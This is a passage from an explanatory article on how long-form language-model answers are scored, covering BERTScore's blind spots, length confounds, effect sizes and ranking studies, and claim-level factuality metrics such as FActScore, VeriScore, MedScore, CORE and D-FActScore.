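| Negation | BERTScore recall | 0.30 | LLM judge | 0.70 |
| Numbers | Embedding similarity | 0.11 | Faithfulness | 0.85 |

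(Faithfulness here is a language model's check of whether the source passages support the answer.)

BERTScore did well when the rewrites changed the grammar or vocabulary, and it ranked near the top when all kinds of rewrite were combined. On negation, its recall had an AUROC of 0.30 and its precision 0.38, both well below chance, so it usually gave the higher score to the answer whose meaning had changed. This may be because adding "not" leaves the other words unchanged, while a rewrite that keeps the meaning often changes more of them. Mehta and colleagues also list BERTScore among the metrics that fail on numbers. The 500 rewrites were spread over eight kinds and an unchanged control group, so each figure rests on a few dozen examples and is approximate. The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so their narrow range cannot explain these failures.

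In *MedMeta*, Ha, Favre and Portet (2026) reversed the meaning of whole answers in a larger experiment. They had seven models write the conclusions of 81 medical meta-analyses, which pool the results of earlier studies, from the abstracts of those studies. In one condition, the researchers first reversed the factual claims in every abstract, and the models wrote fluent but false conclusions from them.

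When the conclusions were based on reversed evidence instead of true evidence, the average score from a panel of three LLM judges fell to about 1 out of 5, from between 2.55 and 3.16 depending on the model. BERTScore hardly changed. It fell for only one model, Gemini Flash 2.5, from 0.855 to 0.845, stayed the same for another, and rose by up to 0.005 for the other five. These changes are all smaller than the standard errors, so they could be due to chance.

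### A wrong answer with an ordinary score

Kyriazi, Kasoura and Prokopidis (2026), in *Pass or Fail?*, tested four models on questions from Greek entrance exams, some for selective schools and some for universities. They graded the open-ended answers with BERTScore and with an LLM judge that followed a marking scheme for each subject. These are the averages, in percent:

| Model | School exams: BERTScore | School exams: judge | University exams: BERTScore | University exams: judge |
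|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.1 | 45.5 | 65.7 | 30.8 |
| KriKri 8B | 68.3 | 69.9 | 64.8 | 59.3 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 69.4 | 83.5 | 66.9 | 74.0 |
| Qwen3 32B | 71.3 | 84.2 | 63.9 | 75.5 |

BERTScore stayed between 64% and 71%, while the judge's averages ranged from 31% to 84%. On the school exams, BERTScore's range was narrow, but it ranked the four models in the same order as the judge. On the university exams, it ranked Qwen3 last, while the judge ranked it first. A narrow range cannot reverse a ranking, so BERTScore did not track answer quality on the university exams, unless the judge was badly wrong.

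The results varied widely by subject. In university-level mathematics, the judge gave Llama 19.5% and Qwen3 93.4%, while their BERTScores were 69.9% and 73.9%. In Latin, Qwen3's BERTScore was nine points below Llama's, although the judge gave Qwen3 twice Llama's score.

One school mathematics problem shows how a wrong answer can score well. Two children, Orpheus and Hypatia, have 27 candies between them. After Orpheus gives Hypatia some, she has twice as many as before, and he has three more than she does. The task is to find how many each had at first, and the correct answer is 21 for Orpheus and 6 for Hypatia. Llama answered 15 and 12. The judge gave this answer 0, but its BERTScore was about 0.70, above Llama's average of 0.66 for the subject.

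The numbers 15 and 12 are what the children have after the exchange, and the reference solution includes them in its working. Nearly everything in the wrong answer therefore had a close match in the reference. (The judge overlooked this too, and wrote that the answer met none of the problem's conditions.)

Kyriazi and colleagues do not explain why Qwen3 scored so low on the university exams, but length is one possible reason. In *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, GPT-OSS 120B ranked second for factual correctness but 29th on BERTScore. Longer outputs tended to have lower BERTScores, with a correlation of −0.37, whereas length had almost no relation to factual correctness. Extra tokens without a counterpart in the reference lower precision, even if what they add is true. That penalty may be partly fair for a summary, which should be brief, but the reader of an explanation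 may need the extra material.

### What happens beyond 512 tokens

BERTScore's 510-token limit, roughly 380 English words, comes from its encoders. BERT and RoBERTa learned a separate vector for each of 512 positions in a text, and special markers take up two of them. The limit applies to both the reference and the answer.

Suppose an answer has 800 tokens and its reference has 400. BERTScore reads only the first 510 tokens of the answer and ignores the last 290, over a third of it. If the main conclusion is in the ignored part and the reference states it too, BERTScore has to match those words in the reference to other words in the answer, which lowers recall. Two answers with the same first 510 tokens get the same score, even if the rest differs.

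This limit matters for reports and other very long answers, and for text that the model splits into many small tokens, such as tables of numbers. It does not explain the bunching in most datasets, because most long-form answers, such as those in ELI5 and FinLFQA, are much shorter than the limit.

### What the proposed repairs fix

Giving rare words more weight addresses dilution by common words, which otherwise have a large influence on the score. *Curious Case of Language Generation Evaluation Metrics* (2020) found that image captions lost 12.9% of their BERTScore when "a" was missing, although omitting a word like "people" would damage the meaning far more.

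BERTScore's optional weighting multiplies each token's best match by its inverse document frequency (idf) and divides by the sum of the weights:

idf(w) = −log(share of the reference texts that contain w)

With natural logarithms, a token in one of 1,000 references has a weight of 6.9, and a token in half of them has a weight of 0.7. If the average weight in a 100-token answer is 2.5, a figure found in only one reference makes up 2.8% of the total weight instead of 1%. The earlier error would then lower precision by 0.0028 instead of 0.001, which is still a small change. This weighting may also make negation harder to detect, since "not" is common and gets a low weight.

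In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the weighting raised the correlation of BERTScore recall with human ratings of image captions from 0.888 to 0.917. For single sentences translated into English, it raised or lowered the correlation of F1 by at most 0.007. They also warn on their software page that the weights become unreliable when there are few references.

Another fix is to change the encoder, the model that produces the vectors. The page for a later version of Zhang and colleagues' software recommends a version of DeBERTa over the default RoBERTa, and PyUp's *bert score*, a log of changes to the software, reports that DeBERTa agrees better with human ratings of translations. This is a real improvement, but the evidence comes from translation, where the reference determines most of what a good answer must contain.

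Training the encoder on text from the right field does not necessarily help. Huang and colleagues repeated their tests with FinBERT, which had extra training on financial documents. On the hardest test, it scored 48.6% accuracy and ordinary BERT scored 48.2%. Training aimed at the specific weakness may work better. *This is not correct!* reports that BERT completed negated sentences correctly after training on a task about negation. BERTScore would still average the improved vectors over every token in the answer.

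Encoders that accept longer texts fix the cutoff. The software supports several, including XLNet and Longformer. According to modern-bert-score's *Source code for modern_bert_score.bert_score*, a newer package uses ModernBERT by default, which accepts about 8,000 tokens. Each encoder has its own floor, so raw scores from different encoders are not comparable. When the encoder reads the whole text, each error also affects the score less in a longer answer. A wrong figure that lowers precision by 0.001 in a 100-token answer lowers it by 0.00005 in a 2,000-token answer.

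## Can these metrics tell a stronger model from a weaker one?

Researchers usually compare two models by their average scores over the same questions. The gap between the averages means little by itself, because scores also vary between questions. In Krishnappa and colleagues' study of Reddit questions, Falcon3 averaged 21.8 on ROUGE-L and Granite3.1 averaged 16.7, a gap of 5.1 points. The standard deviation of scores for individual answers was 13.6 for Falcon3 and 6.3 for Granite3.1.

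Cohen's d, the most common measure of effect size, divides the gap by this spread:

d = (average of model A − average of model B) / standard deviation of the scores

The two standard deviations combine to 10.6 (the square root of the mean of their squares), so d is 5.1/10.6, or 0.48. When both models answer the same questions, researchers often use a paired version of d. They subtract one model's score from the other's on each question, then divide the average difference by the standard deviation of the differences. Krishnappa and colleagues used the paired version and got 0.40 for these two models.

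By convention, a d below 0.2 is negligible, 0.2 to 0.5 is small, 0.5 to 0.8 is medium, and above 0.8 is large. If the differences follow a bell curve, the higher-scoring model wins on 54% of the questions at a paired d of 0.1, 74% at 0.63, and 98% at 2.

Statistical significance depends on the number of questions, n, as well as the effect size, d. A paired gap is significant at the usual 5% level if d is above roughly 1.96/√n. That threshold is 0.29 for the 47 questions in the LongEval experiment described earlier, but only 0.02 for Krishnappa and colleagues' 11,528 questions, so almost any gap in their data is significant. A significant gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but it may come from answer length or style instead of quality.

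### Eight models on financial reports

Long and colleagues built FinLFQA to test whether models can answer financial questions and support what they write. Each question concerns two companies in the same industry. The model receives passages and tables from both companies' reports for the same quarter, typically about 40 paragraphs, and usually has to calculate something, such as a margin or a change over a year. It must also divide its answer into clauses and, for each one, give the supporting paragraphs, the code for any calculation and the relevant financial concepts. Annotators supplied the same for the reference answers, which average 3.4 clauses.

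The researchers tested eight models, from Llama 3.2 1B to GPT-4o, in three settings. In the post-hoc setting, the model writes its answer and then adds the support. In the end-to-end setting, it produces both together. In iterative refinement, it also runs its own code, criticizes its answer and revises it.

Besides ROUGE-L and BERTScore, Long and colleagues used numerical F1, which compares the numbers in the answer with those in the reference, and evidence F1, which does the same for the cited paragraphs. They also had GPT-4o judge each answer, after checking its scores against finance experts' scores on a small sample. It gives 1 to 5 points each for accuracy, correct numbers and support from the reports, so totals range from 3 to 15.

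Under iterative refinement, GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama 3.2 3B had these averages on the 302 development questions:

| Measure | GPT-4o | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | 86.8 | 86.8 |
| ROUGE-L | 20.0 | 20.6 |
| LLM judge (3 to 15) | 13.5 | 6.7 |
| Numerical F1 | 38.9 | 18.5 |
| Evidence F1 | 53.1 | 10.0 |

The two models have the same BERTScore, and the weaker one has a slightly higher ROUGE-L score, but GPT-4o scores much higher on the other measures. On the 706 test questions, both models also have the same BERTScore, 85.7, while their scores from the judge are 13.2 and 6.5.

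This is an extreme case, though. In the post-hoc setting, both metrics correctly rank GPT-4o above Llama 3.2 3B, by 87.5 to 86.6 on BERTScore and 23.1 to 19.1 on ROUGE-L.

BERTScore also gives clearly lower scores to the weakest model, Llama 3.2 1B, which scored between 80.3 and 84.6 on the development questions, depending on the setting. The six larger models scored between 86.6 and 88.2, so Long and colleagues' statement that all models score about 88 is roughly true only of them. The paper gives averages without standard deviations, so one cannot calculate Cohen's d for any of these gaps.

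### Ranking the six larger models

Few developers need a metric to tell them that GPT-4o is better than a model with one billion parameters. They are more likely to be choosing between several good models. One can test the metrics on this harder task by ranking FinLFQA's six larger models on each measure and comparing the result with the judge's ranking. A rank correlation of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation and −1 means the reverse order. Long and colleagues' published averages give these correlations:

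| Measure | Post-hoc, development questions | Post-hoc, test questions | End-to-end, development questions | Iterative refinement, development questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | −0.14 | 0.00 | −0.26 | −0.13 |
| BERTScore | 0.00 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.37 |
| Numerical F1 | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| Evidence F1 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.00 | 0.14 |

Only numerical F1 agrees fairly well with the judge's ranking in all three settings. Evidence F1 does so in the post-hoc setting but has almost no relation to the ranking in the other two.

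These figures are rough. They have no confidence intervals, and with only six models a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be significant at the 5% level, so even 0.81 could be chance. The four columns are not independent tests, because they cover the same models. The judge isn't neutral either. A third of its score is for correct numbers, so it should agree somewhat with numerical F1. It is also GPT-4o, one of the models being graded, and it ranks itself first. Without GPT-4o among the graded models, the 0.81 falls to 0.67.

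The correlation also depends heavily on which models are compared. Including the two small Llama models raises the correlation in the first column from −0.14 to 0.53 for ROUGE-L and from 0.00 to 0.59 for BERTScore. A study that mixes very weak and very strong models can therefore make a metric look useful even if it can't rank the strong ones.

Developers also use these metrics to decide whether a change to a system has helped, and the scores can mislead them. When Llama 3.2 3B went from end-to-end generation to iterative refinement, its ROUGE-L rose from 18.5 to 20.6 and its BERTScore from 85.8 to 86.8, but its judge score fell from 7.5 to 6.7 and its numerical F1 from 19.9 to 18.5. On the test questions, the same two scores rose and the same two fell. Phi-4 gained 5.3 points of ROUGE-L between the post-hoc setting and iterative refinement, while its judge score fell from 13.0 to 12.5.

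One possible reason is length. The revision instructions call for concise wording, which may bring the answers closer to the typical reference length of about 50 words. Long and colleagues do not test this.

### How far above a random answer?

An average score is easier to interpret if we know what an irrelevant answer would score. Krishnappa and colleagues repeated the mismatched-answer test described earlier for ROUGE-L with every metric in RECOM, their dataset of Reddit questions. They shuffled each model's own answers to make mismatched pairs, whose average score is the metric's random floor. Shuffling doesn't change the answers' style or length, so a gap between the real score and the floor must come from how well the answers fit their questions.

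They then calculated two effect sizes for each metric. The d between real and mismatched answers measures validity, and the largest d between any two of the five models measures discriminative power. These are the results for discriminative power, with the floors and the models' averages multiplied by 100:

| Metric | Random floor | Averages of the five models | Largest d between two models | Largest d after controlling for length |
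|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 12.3 | 16.7 to 21.8 | 0.40 | – |
| BERTScore precision | 83.5 | 84.8 to 86.7 | 0.63 | 0.09 |
| BERTScore F1 | 84.3 | 85.3 to 86.6 | 0.53 | 0.11 |
| MoverScore | −6.7 | −2.1 to −0.8 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| Embedding cosine | 4.7 | 28.6 to 29.2 | below 0.1 | – |

(MoverScore also compares token vectors, but instead of finding the best match for each token, it calculates the lowest total cost of moving all of one text's vectors onto the other's.)

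Embedding cosine is very good at detecting relevant answers. The real answers score about 24 points above the floor, an effect size (d) of about 2. But the five models' scores are within 0.6 points of each other, and the difference between any two models is less than a small effect.

BERTScore precision appears to separate the models better than any other metric in the study, but its d between real and mismatched answers is about 0.8, much lower than cosine's.

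The floor also affects how to read BERTScore's rescaled values. Rescaling should put random pairs near 0, but answers to the wrong question still had a rescaled F1 of 13.8, and the five models scored between 19.8 and 26.6. The floor is probably this high because each answer's score is the highest it gets against any of the replies to a question. A rescaled score of 20 here is therefore only about 6 points above the floor.

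### How much of the difference is length?

BERTScore precision ranked the models almost exactly from the shortest answers to the longest. Qwen2.5 came first with an average of 12 words, followed by Falcon3 with 15 and Mistral with 27. Granite3.1 and Llama 3.1, with 32 and 33 words, were nearly tied for last. The human replies were also short, which favors short answers on precision.

To remove the effect of length, Krishnappa and colleagues fitted one straight line to all 57,640 answers, predicting each score from the answer's word count. They subtracted the predicted score from the actual one and recalculated d from the differences. Llama's answers are on average 21 words longer than Qwen's. If each extra word lowered precision by 0.08 points, length would explain 1.7 of the 1.9 points between them.

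After this correction, the largest d for BERTScore precision fell from 0.63 to 0.09, so the apparent moderate difference between the models was mostly due to the length of their answers.

The correction may remove too much. If the models with shorter answers were also better, fitting one line to all five models would count part of their advantage as an effect of length. Five models are too few to separate the effect of length from that of quality. But the same correction lowered MoverScore's largest d only from 0.37 to 0.34. MoverScore therefore reflects some difference between the models other than length, though the study does not establish that this difference is one of quality.

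### Why does embedding cosine separate the models so poorly?

Krishnappa and colleagues suspect that the reason is how the encoders were trained. The sentence encoders, unlike BERTScore's encoder, were trained to place related texts near each other. This makes an answer about the wrong topic easy to spot, but it also puts five relevant answers to one question in the same small region, whether they are good or bad.

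This is plausible but untested. A direct test would compare two encoders that differ only in this training.

A hint comes from an earlier version of the study, *Assessing LLM Reliability on Temporally Recent Open-Domain Questions* (Krishnappa, Das and colleagues, 2026), which compared four models using RoBERTa, an encoder without this kind of training. The reference for each question was a summary of the human replies, written by Llama 3.1 8B. All four models had an average cosine similarity above 99%, and the researchers concluded that the models preserved the meaning of the human replies while changing the words.

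That conclusion doesn't follow, because they didn't measure a random floor, meaning the score for an answer to a different question. Given the anisotropy described earlier, that score might also have been close to 99%.

Still, the models differed clearly within this narrow range. Mistral averaged 99.5% and Gemma 2 99.2%, but 59% of Mistral's answers scored above 99.5%, compared with 11% of Gemma 2's. So the encoder without this training did separate the models, as the explanation predicts. But this is weak evidence, because the models and references also differed from those in the later study, and the researchers did not control for length.

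### Were the five models really different?

A small d between two models can mean that the metric misses a real difference, or that the models differ little. RECOM can't fully determine which is the case, because nobody has independently ranked its five models by quality. All five have between 7 and 10 billion parameters and had to answer in under 50 words, which is short for a long-form answer.

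Krishnappa and colleagues had three LLM judges grade the answers to 1,000 of the questions. The judges' grades clearly separated real answers from mismatched ones, with a d between 2.0 and 3.5. But when the judges graded how well an answer reflected the human replies, the largest d between two models was only 0.10 to 0.16, depending on the judge. This suggests that the models were in fact close in quality, though the researchers did not check the judges against human ratings.

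The judges separated the models more clearly on relevance, where the largest d was 0.40 to 0.57. They tended to give higher relevance scores to models that wrote longer answers, while BERTScore precision was higher for models that wrote shorter ones. Two measures can therefore both separate a group of models but rank them in nearly opposite orders.

In FinLFQA, GPT-4o and Llama 3.2 3B clearly differ in quality, so their equal BERTScores under iterative refinement are a failure of the metric.

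### Results for newer models

Tests with models from 2026 show similar failures. *MedConclusion* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models the background, methods and results from 30,000 biomedical abstracts and asked them to write the conclusion. The reference was each abstract's original conclusion.

ROUGE-L barely separated GPT-5.4 (0.21) from Llama 3.2 1B (0.20). GPT-5.4 mini, the judge, scored the two models' conclusions 73.2 and 54.2 out of 100 for closeness in meaning to the reference, and 84.6 and 66.1 for not contradicting it. The judge is from the same model family as GPT-5.4, which may have raised GPT-5.4's scores a little but probably doesn't explain a gap of 19 points.

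In Li and colleagues' experiment, ROUGE-L mainly measured how little a model's conclusions exceeded the length of the references. Their averages for the 15 models give a rank correlation of −0.86 between ROUGE-L and the length of the conclusions, but only 0.13 between ROUGE-L and the judge's score for meaning. (Both are approximate, because the paper rounds ROUGE-L to two decimals.) DeepSeek-V3.2 had the highest ROUGE-L, at 0.23, and wrote the shortest conclusions, although they were still 1.7 times as long as the references.

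The judge also separated the strongest models only weakly, with the top six within 2.4 points of each other on meaning. Li and colleagues see this as a general limit of comparing answers with a reference, whether a formula or a language model makes the comparison.

The Greek university exams described earlier allow a comparison between Llama 3.1 8B and KriKri 8B, an improved version with extra training on Greek. On the open-ended questions, Kyriazi and colleagues' judge gave KriKri the higher average in all ten subjects, by 19 to 42 points out of 100. KriKri's average BERTScore was higher in only six of the ten, little better than the five expected by chance.

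### Tasks where the rankings hold up better

The metrics do better when the task leaves a writer fewer choices. For summaries of German documents, *MÖVE* reports that BERTScore and a measure of factual correctness ranked most of its 39 models consistently. The large disagreements involved only six models, whose summaries were on average more than three times as long as the references. A developer can easily compare these lengths in advance to see when BERTScore's ranking is likely to be wrong.

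Clinical notes are another example. In *When Reasoning Hurts*, Faisal (2026) had three models turn 326 doctor-patient conversations into notes with four fixed sections: the patient's report, the doctor's observations, the assessment and the plan. Each model worked with and without its reasoning mode, and with and without a sample note to imitate, for 12 setups in all. Faisal averaged seven similarity metrics, including ROUGE-L and BERTScore, into one score.

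A version of GPT-5.4 without reasoning ranked first by this combined score and by two LLM judges. Turning on reasoning lowered the scores of GPT-5.4's notes on all three measures. Without a sample note, the combined score fell from 0.515 to 0.454, and the 95% confidence intervals did not overlap. The judges' ratings fell by 0.8 and 1.1 points on a 5-point scale.

But the combined score could not separate the best setups. GPT-5.4 scored 0.527 with a sample note and DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 0.521, with overlapping intervals. The judges also saw the reference notes, so they too may have rewarded similar wording. Because Faisal's main comparison uses the average of seven metrics, it doesn't show how well ROUGE-L or BERTScore would do alone.

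German legal exams require an answer to apply each rule to the facts in a set order. In *BenGER* (2026), ROUGE scores had a correlation of 0.68 with the grades that human reviewers gave 45 such answers without knowing who or what wrote them. The correlation is across single answers, so it doesn't directly measure whether ROUGE ranks models correctly, but it is much better than the results on open questions.

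ROUGE's agreement with an LLM judge also depended on the kind of legal question. The correlation was 0.69 and 0.52 on two sets of model-written answers, and 0.25 on a third set, which answered questions about legal principles.

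## How is the accuracy of single claims measured?

One can check each claim in an answer separately against a trusted source, such as an encyclopedia or a company's filings. Claim precision is the share of an answer's claims that the source supports. It needs no reference answer, so it does not penalize a correct answer for making different points from those a human writer chose.

Most measures of claim precision follow roughly the same steps, with language models doing the splitting and the checking:

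1. Split the answer into claims, which are short statements that can each be true or false.
2. Rewrite each claim so that it makes sense by itself, for example by replacing "it" with the company's name.
3. Drop whatever nobody can check, such as opinions and greetings.
4. Search the source for passages about each claim.
5. Label the claim as supported or unsupported by those passages.
6. Divide the number of supported claims by the number of claims checked.

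Take the two net-margin answers from earlier. Suppose the question was how a company's net margin changed in 2024, and its annual reports give 12% for 2023 and 15% for 2024. One way of splitting the answers is:

| Answer | Claim | Do the reports support it? |
|---|---|---|
| A | Net margin was 12% before the change | Yes |
| A | Net margin rose in 2024 | Yes |
| A | Net margin reached 51% in 2024 | No |
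| B | Net margin improved in 2024 | Yes |
| B | The improvement was three percentage points | Yes |
| B | Net margin reached 15% in 2024 | Yes |

A has a claim precision of 2/3, or 0.67, and B has 3/3, or 1. This reverses their order under ROUGE-L, where A scored 0.89 and B scored 0.12.

B's text mentions neither net margin nor 2024, so its score depends on step 2, where the program has to take both from the question. If the program interpreted "profitability" as another measure, it might reject true claims. A's score depends on how its text is split. A would score zero if the splitter kept "Net margin rose from 12% to 51% in 2024" as a single claim, and 0.75 if it added the claim "The company has a net margin".

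### From FActScore to VeriScore

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) popularized this method in *FActScore*. They check claims instead of sentences because one sentence often contains both true and false information. In biographies written by ChatGPT, sentences contained 4.4 pieces of information on average, and 40% mixed supported and unsupported ones. Their unit is the "atomic fact", a short sentence with one piece of information. A model's FActScore is its average claim precision over the prompts it answered.

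The measure assumes that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a claim, that all claims matter equally, and that the source does not contradict itself. Min and colleagues chose biographies and Wikipedia because they fit these assumptions fairly well. They asked three systems for biographies of 183 people and had annotators check every claim. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3%, and PerplexityAI, which searches the web, 71.5%. When two annotators labeled the same claims, they agreed on 88% to 96% of them, depending on the system.

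Human checking cost $4 per biography, so the researchers also built an automatic version, which retrieves Wikipedia passages and asks a language model whether each claim is true. Their reported error of less than 2 percentage points depends on choosing the best variant for each system. One variant, based on the open model LLaMA, was off by 1.4 points for InstructGPT, 0.4 for ChatGPT and 9.9 for PerplexityAI. Another, which used ChatGPT as the checker, was off by 5.1, 6.8 and 0.8 points, respectively.

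Both variants still ranked the three systems correctly. When the researchers used them to score 12 models and a set of human-written biographies, their scores had a correlation of 0.99. So the automatic version is better at ranking models than at estimating their exact scores. It is also less reliable for single claims than the small errors suggest, because wrong labels in opposite directions cancel out in an average.

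SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, extended the method beyond biographies in 2024. It came with LongFact, a set of prompts that GPT-4 wrote on 38 topics. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) reports that SAFE splits answers with FActScore's prompt, rewrites claims with vague references, and drops those that a model labels irrelevant. SAFE then checks the remaining claims with Google Search instead of a fixed source. *HalluLens* (2025) reports that SAFE uses GPT-3.5 as its language model.

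Song and colleagues designed VeriScore for answers that contain more than plain facts. If an explanation of plant pigments compares one of them to a superhero's cape, FActScore and SAFE extract the comparison as a claim and can then count it against the model. VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims, each describing one event or state with the details needed to identify it, such as the time and place. The model that extracts the claims from a sentence also receives the question, up to three sentences before it and one after, so it can replace pronouns in the same step. VeriScore then uses each claim as a Google query and checks it against up to ten results. In GPT-4's answers to ELI5 questions, it found 1.7 verifiable claims per sentence, compared with 0.03 in invented stories.

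Three annotators compared the claims that VeriScore and SAFE extracted from 120 texts, and preferred VeriScore's in 334 of 360 judgments, or 93%. The test somewhat favored VeriScore because the annotators had to choose the list with the least uncheckable material, which VeriScore was designed to exclude. The researchers also left out SAFE's relevance check to save time and money.

| | FActScore (2023) | SAFE (2024) | VeriScore (2024) |
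|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | One piece of information | The same, rewritten to stand alone | One event or state with its details |
| Source | Wikipedia | Google Search | Google Search |
| Uncheckable statements | Counted as claims | Dropped only if a model finds them irrelevant | Left out during splitting |
| Comparison with people | Two main variants off by 0.4 to 9.9 points | Annotators preferred its claims to VeriScore's 7% of the time | Its open checker had an F1 of 0.84 against human labels |

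The figures in the last row measure different things, so they do not show which measure agrees best with people.

Later versions mostly keep the procedure and change the models or the speed. *OpenFActScore* (2025) is an open-source version of FActScore with the same assumptions. *VeriFastScore* (2025) aims to make VeriScore faster, since VeriScore took about four hours on one graphics processor just to extract the claims from 400 answers. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) still used VeriScore as its main measure, with GPT-5 as the underlying model.

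### The splitter changes the score

In *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024) tested how much FActScore depends on the way a text is split into claims. They took 6,000 biographies written by 12 models, from Min and colleagues' data, and split them using seven methods, leaving the rest of FActScore unchanged. Across the seven methods, the average number of claims per biography ranged from 20 to 44, and the average score ranged from 24.1% to 35.3%.

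Most of this range in scores came from one splitter, which divided sentences by their grammar and produced claims such as "Rights are civil". GPT-4 came third with this splitter, behind ChatGPT and Alpaca 65B, but first with the other six. Those six all prompted a language model, and their averages were much closer, from 33.0% to 35.3%.

Even among these six, GPT-4's score varied from 51.1% to 56.1%, while its lead over ChatGPT was never more than 4 points. The choice of splitter can therefore affect a score more than the choice between two models, so scores from studies with different splitters are not comparable. The ranking is much more stable if every answer goes through the same splitter, though models with similar scores can still change order.

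Wanner and colleagues recommend removing any claim that the original sentence does not support, so that a model does not lose points for claims that the splitter added. This filtering did little to reduce the differences between splitters. Average scores still ranged from 27.6% to 38.0% depending on the splitter, and the grammar-based splitter still ranked GPT-4 below ChatGPT.

They also wrote a splitter that breaks sentences down further, into single properties of things and relations between them. It produced 42 claims per biography that the original sentences supported, compared with 32 for FActScore's own splitter. Smaller claims make it easier to see exactly what is wrong, but a higher count alone does not mean the resulting score is more accurate.

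### Medical answers and lost context

A claim's meaning can change when a splitter takes it out of its sentence. One medical answer stated that a doctor may recommend a specialist if certain tests are rare or uncommon. FActScore's splitter turned this into three claims, including "The tests are rare," which the answer had given only as a condition.

*MedScore* (Huang, DeLucia and colleagues, 2025) examines claims in medical answers, which are full of conditional statements, advice and sympathy. The researchers collected 300 questions that people had asked doctors on Reddit and had Llama 3.1 405B rewrite the doctors' replies, adding explanations and kind words but keeping the medical advice. They split the rewritten answers into claims with FActScore, VeriScore and their own measure, MedScore, and two annotators checked the claims from three of the answers. GPT-4o then judged all the claims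 from its own knowledge, and another model judged them against passages from medical literature.

| Splitter | Claims per answer | Valid claims in the three answers | Supported, according to GPT-4o | Supported by medical literature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 28.6 | 14 of 75 | 32% | 45% |
| MedScore | 13.6 | 28 of 39 | 70% | 63% |
| VeriScore | 3.9 | 9 of 10 | 82% | 65% |

The same answers score 32% or 82% depending on which splitter divides them into claims. FActScore's splitter made claims out of remarks such as "I spoke to your doctor", which no medical text can confirm. VeriScore's claims were nearly all valid, but it extracted few and found none in 44 of the 300 answers, so an error in one of those 44 would not affect the score.

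MedScore proposes to fix these errors with a prompt that lists each type of error to avoid, includes eight medical examples and gives the surrounding text. In the three hand-checked answers, it extracted twice as many valid claims as FActScore's splitter and about three times as many as VeriScore's. However, three answers are a very small sample, and the researchers had developed the prompt on this dataset.

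MedScore was also tested on health answers from Yahoo that had not been used to develop it. Annotators had already marked the passages that contained causes, suggestions or information rather than personal experiences or questions. According to a language model, 65% of MedScore's claims followed from these passages, compared with 60% for FActScore and 82% for VeriScore. However, VeriScore found no claims in 54% of the answers. MedScore's main advantage over VeriScore is that it covers more of each answer.

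Some claims cannot be shortened without losing their meaning. Song and colleagues cite the claim that Chuck Norris's victory in a 1968 championship solidified his reputation as one of the best martial artists in the world. A checker could confirm the victory and the reputation separately without learning whether the victory strengthened the reputation. Explanations contain many such links. A sample of 200 claims from GPT-4's answers to ELI5 questions averaged 12 words per claim, compared with 7 in a sample of FActScore's claims from biographies.

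### Trivial and repeated claims

A model can raise its claim precision by writing only what is obviously true. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CORE*, point out that a biography of Joe Biden could get a perfect score by repeating ten times that he is a human. To see how far this could go, they trained Mistral 7B and GPT-2, a much weaker model, to write biographies full of trivial facts or repetition. These are the FActScores in percent, with and without their repair, CORE:

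| Biographies | FActScore | FActScore with CORE |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, ordinary | 54.0 | 49.6 |
| Mistral, trivial facts | 83.0 | 36.2 |
| Mistral, repeated facts | 78.0 | 21.9 |
| GPT-2, trivial facts | 82.2 | 0.7 |
| GPT-2, repeated facts | 35.4 | 5.4 |

Without CORE, GPT-2's trivial biographies score far above Mistral's ordinary ones. Repetition raises GPT-2's score less, probably because a model has to produce a correct fact about a person before it can repeat one.

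CORE filters the claims before the checking begins. It first removes duplicates by choosing a set in which no claim entails another, meaning that none of them guarantees the truth of another. For instance, "Michael Collins was a pilot" follows from "Michael Collins was the Command Module Pilot", so only one of the two can stay. To decide which claims to keep, CORE compares them with a list of statements that are true of almost anyone, such as "this person exists", and gives each claim c the weight

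w(c) = −log P(c | the trivial statements)

where P is a model's estimate of how likely the claim is, given those statements. A claim that is 99% likely has a weight of 0.01, while one that is 1% likely has a weight of 4.6. CORE keeps the set with the highest total weight and discards claims that the trivial statements already entail.

The repair worked well against both tricks. It also worked well when Jiang and colleagues added it to SAFE, where it lowered the score for trivial biographies from 84.8% to 29.6% and left ordinary ones at about 61%. On medical questions, however, it also lowered the score of ordinary answers, from 83.4% to 71.3%.

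CORE does not repair claims that lack context. Huang, DeLucia and colleagues applied it to MedScore's 39 claims from the three hand-checked answers. It removed 13, including 9 valid ones, and the share of valid claims rose only from 72% to 73%.

Few models write like this unless someone trains them to, so the problem is most serious when developers use claim precision as a training target. Splitters can also create repetition. SAFE split one sentence about a museum into four overlapping claims, from "Longwood House is a place" to "Longwood House is one of the best Napoleonic Museums in the world." One sentence can therefore count several times, whether it is right or wrong.

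### True claims that add up to a false account

Wikipedia has articles on two men named Dick Hanley, a swimmer born in 1936 and an American football figure who died in 1970. In *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, Chiang and Lee (2024) asked Llama 2 13B for a biography of Dick Hanley, and it described a single man who was born in 1936 and died in 1970. No such man existed, but the biography has a FActScore of 100% because Wikipedia supports each claim.

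Their repair, D-FActScore, first groups the claims that a reader would take to be about the same person. It then finds the Wikipedia article that best fits each group and checks the whole group against that article alone. Annotators applied both measures to 100 biographies from each of three models, using names that several people share:

| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.3 | 92.1 |
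| Llama 2 13B | 94.8 | 78.4 |
| Tulu 2 13B | 91.9 | 83.2 |

FActScore ranked Llama above Tulu, but D-FActScore reversed the order. Llama copied more text from the retrieved passages, which made its individual claims more accurate, but it was worse at distinguishing people who share a name. The two metrics would differ much less for names that only one person has.

The automatic version of D-FActScore ranked the three models in the same order as the annotators did. Its scores were up to 8 points too high, and for single biographies they correlated at 0.75 with the human scores. The metric is accurate enough to identify models that often mix up people, but not to judge any one biography with confidence.

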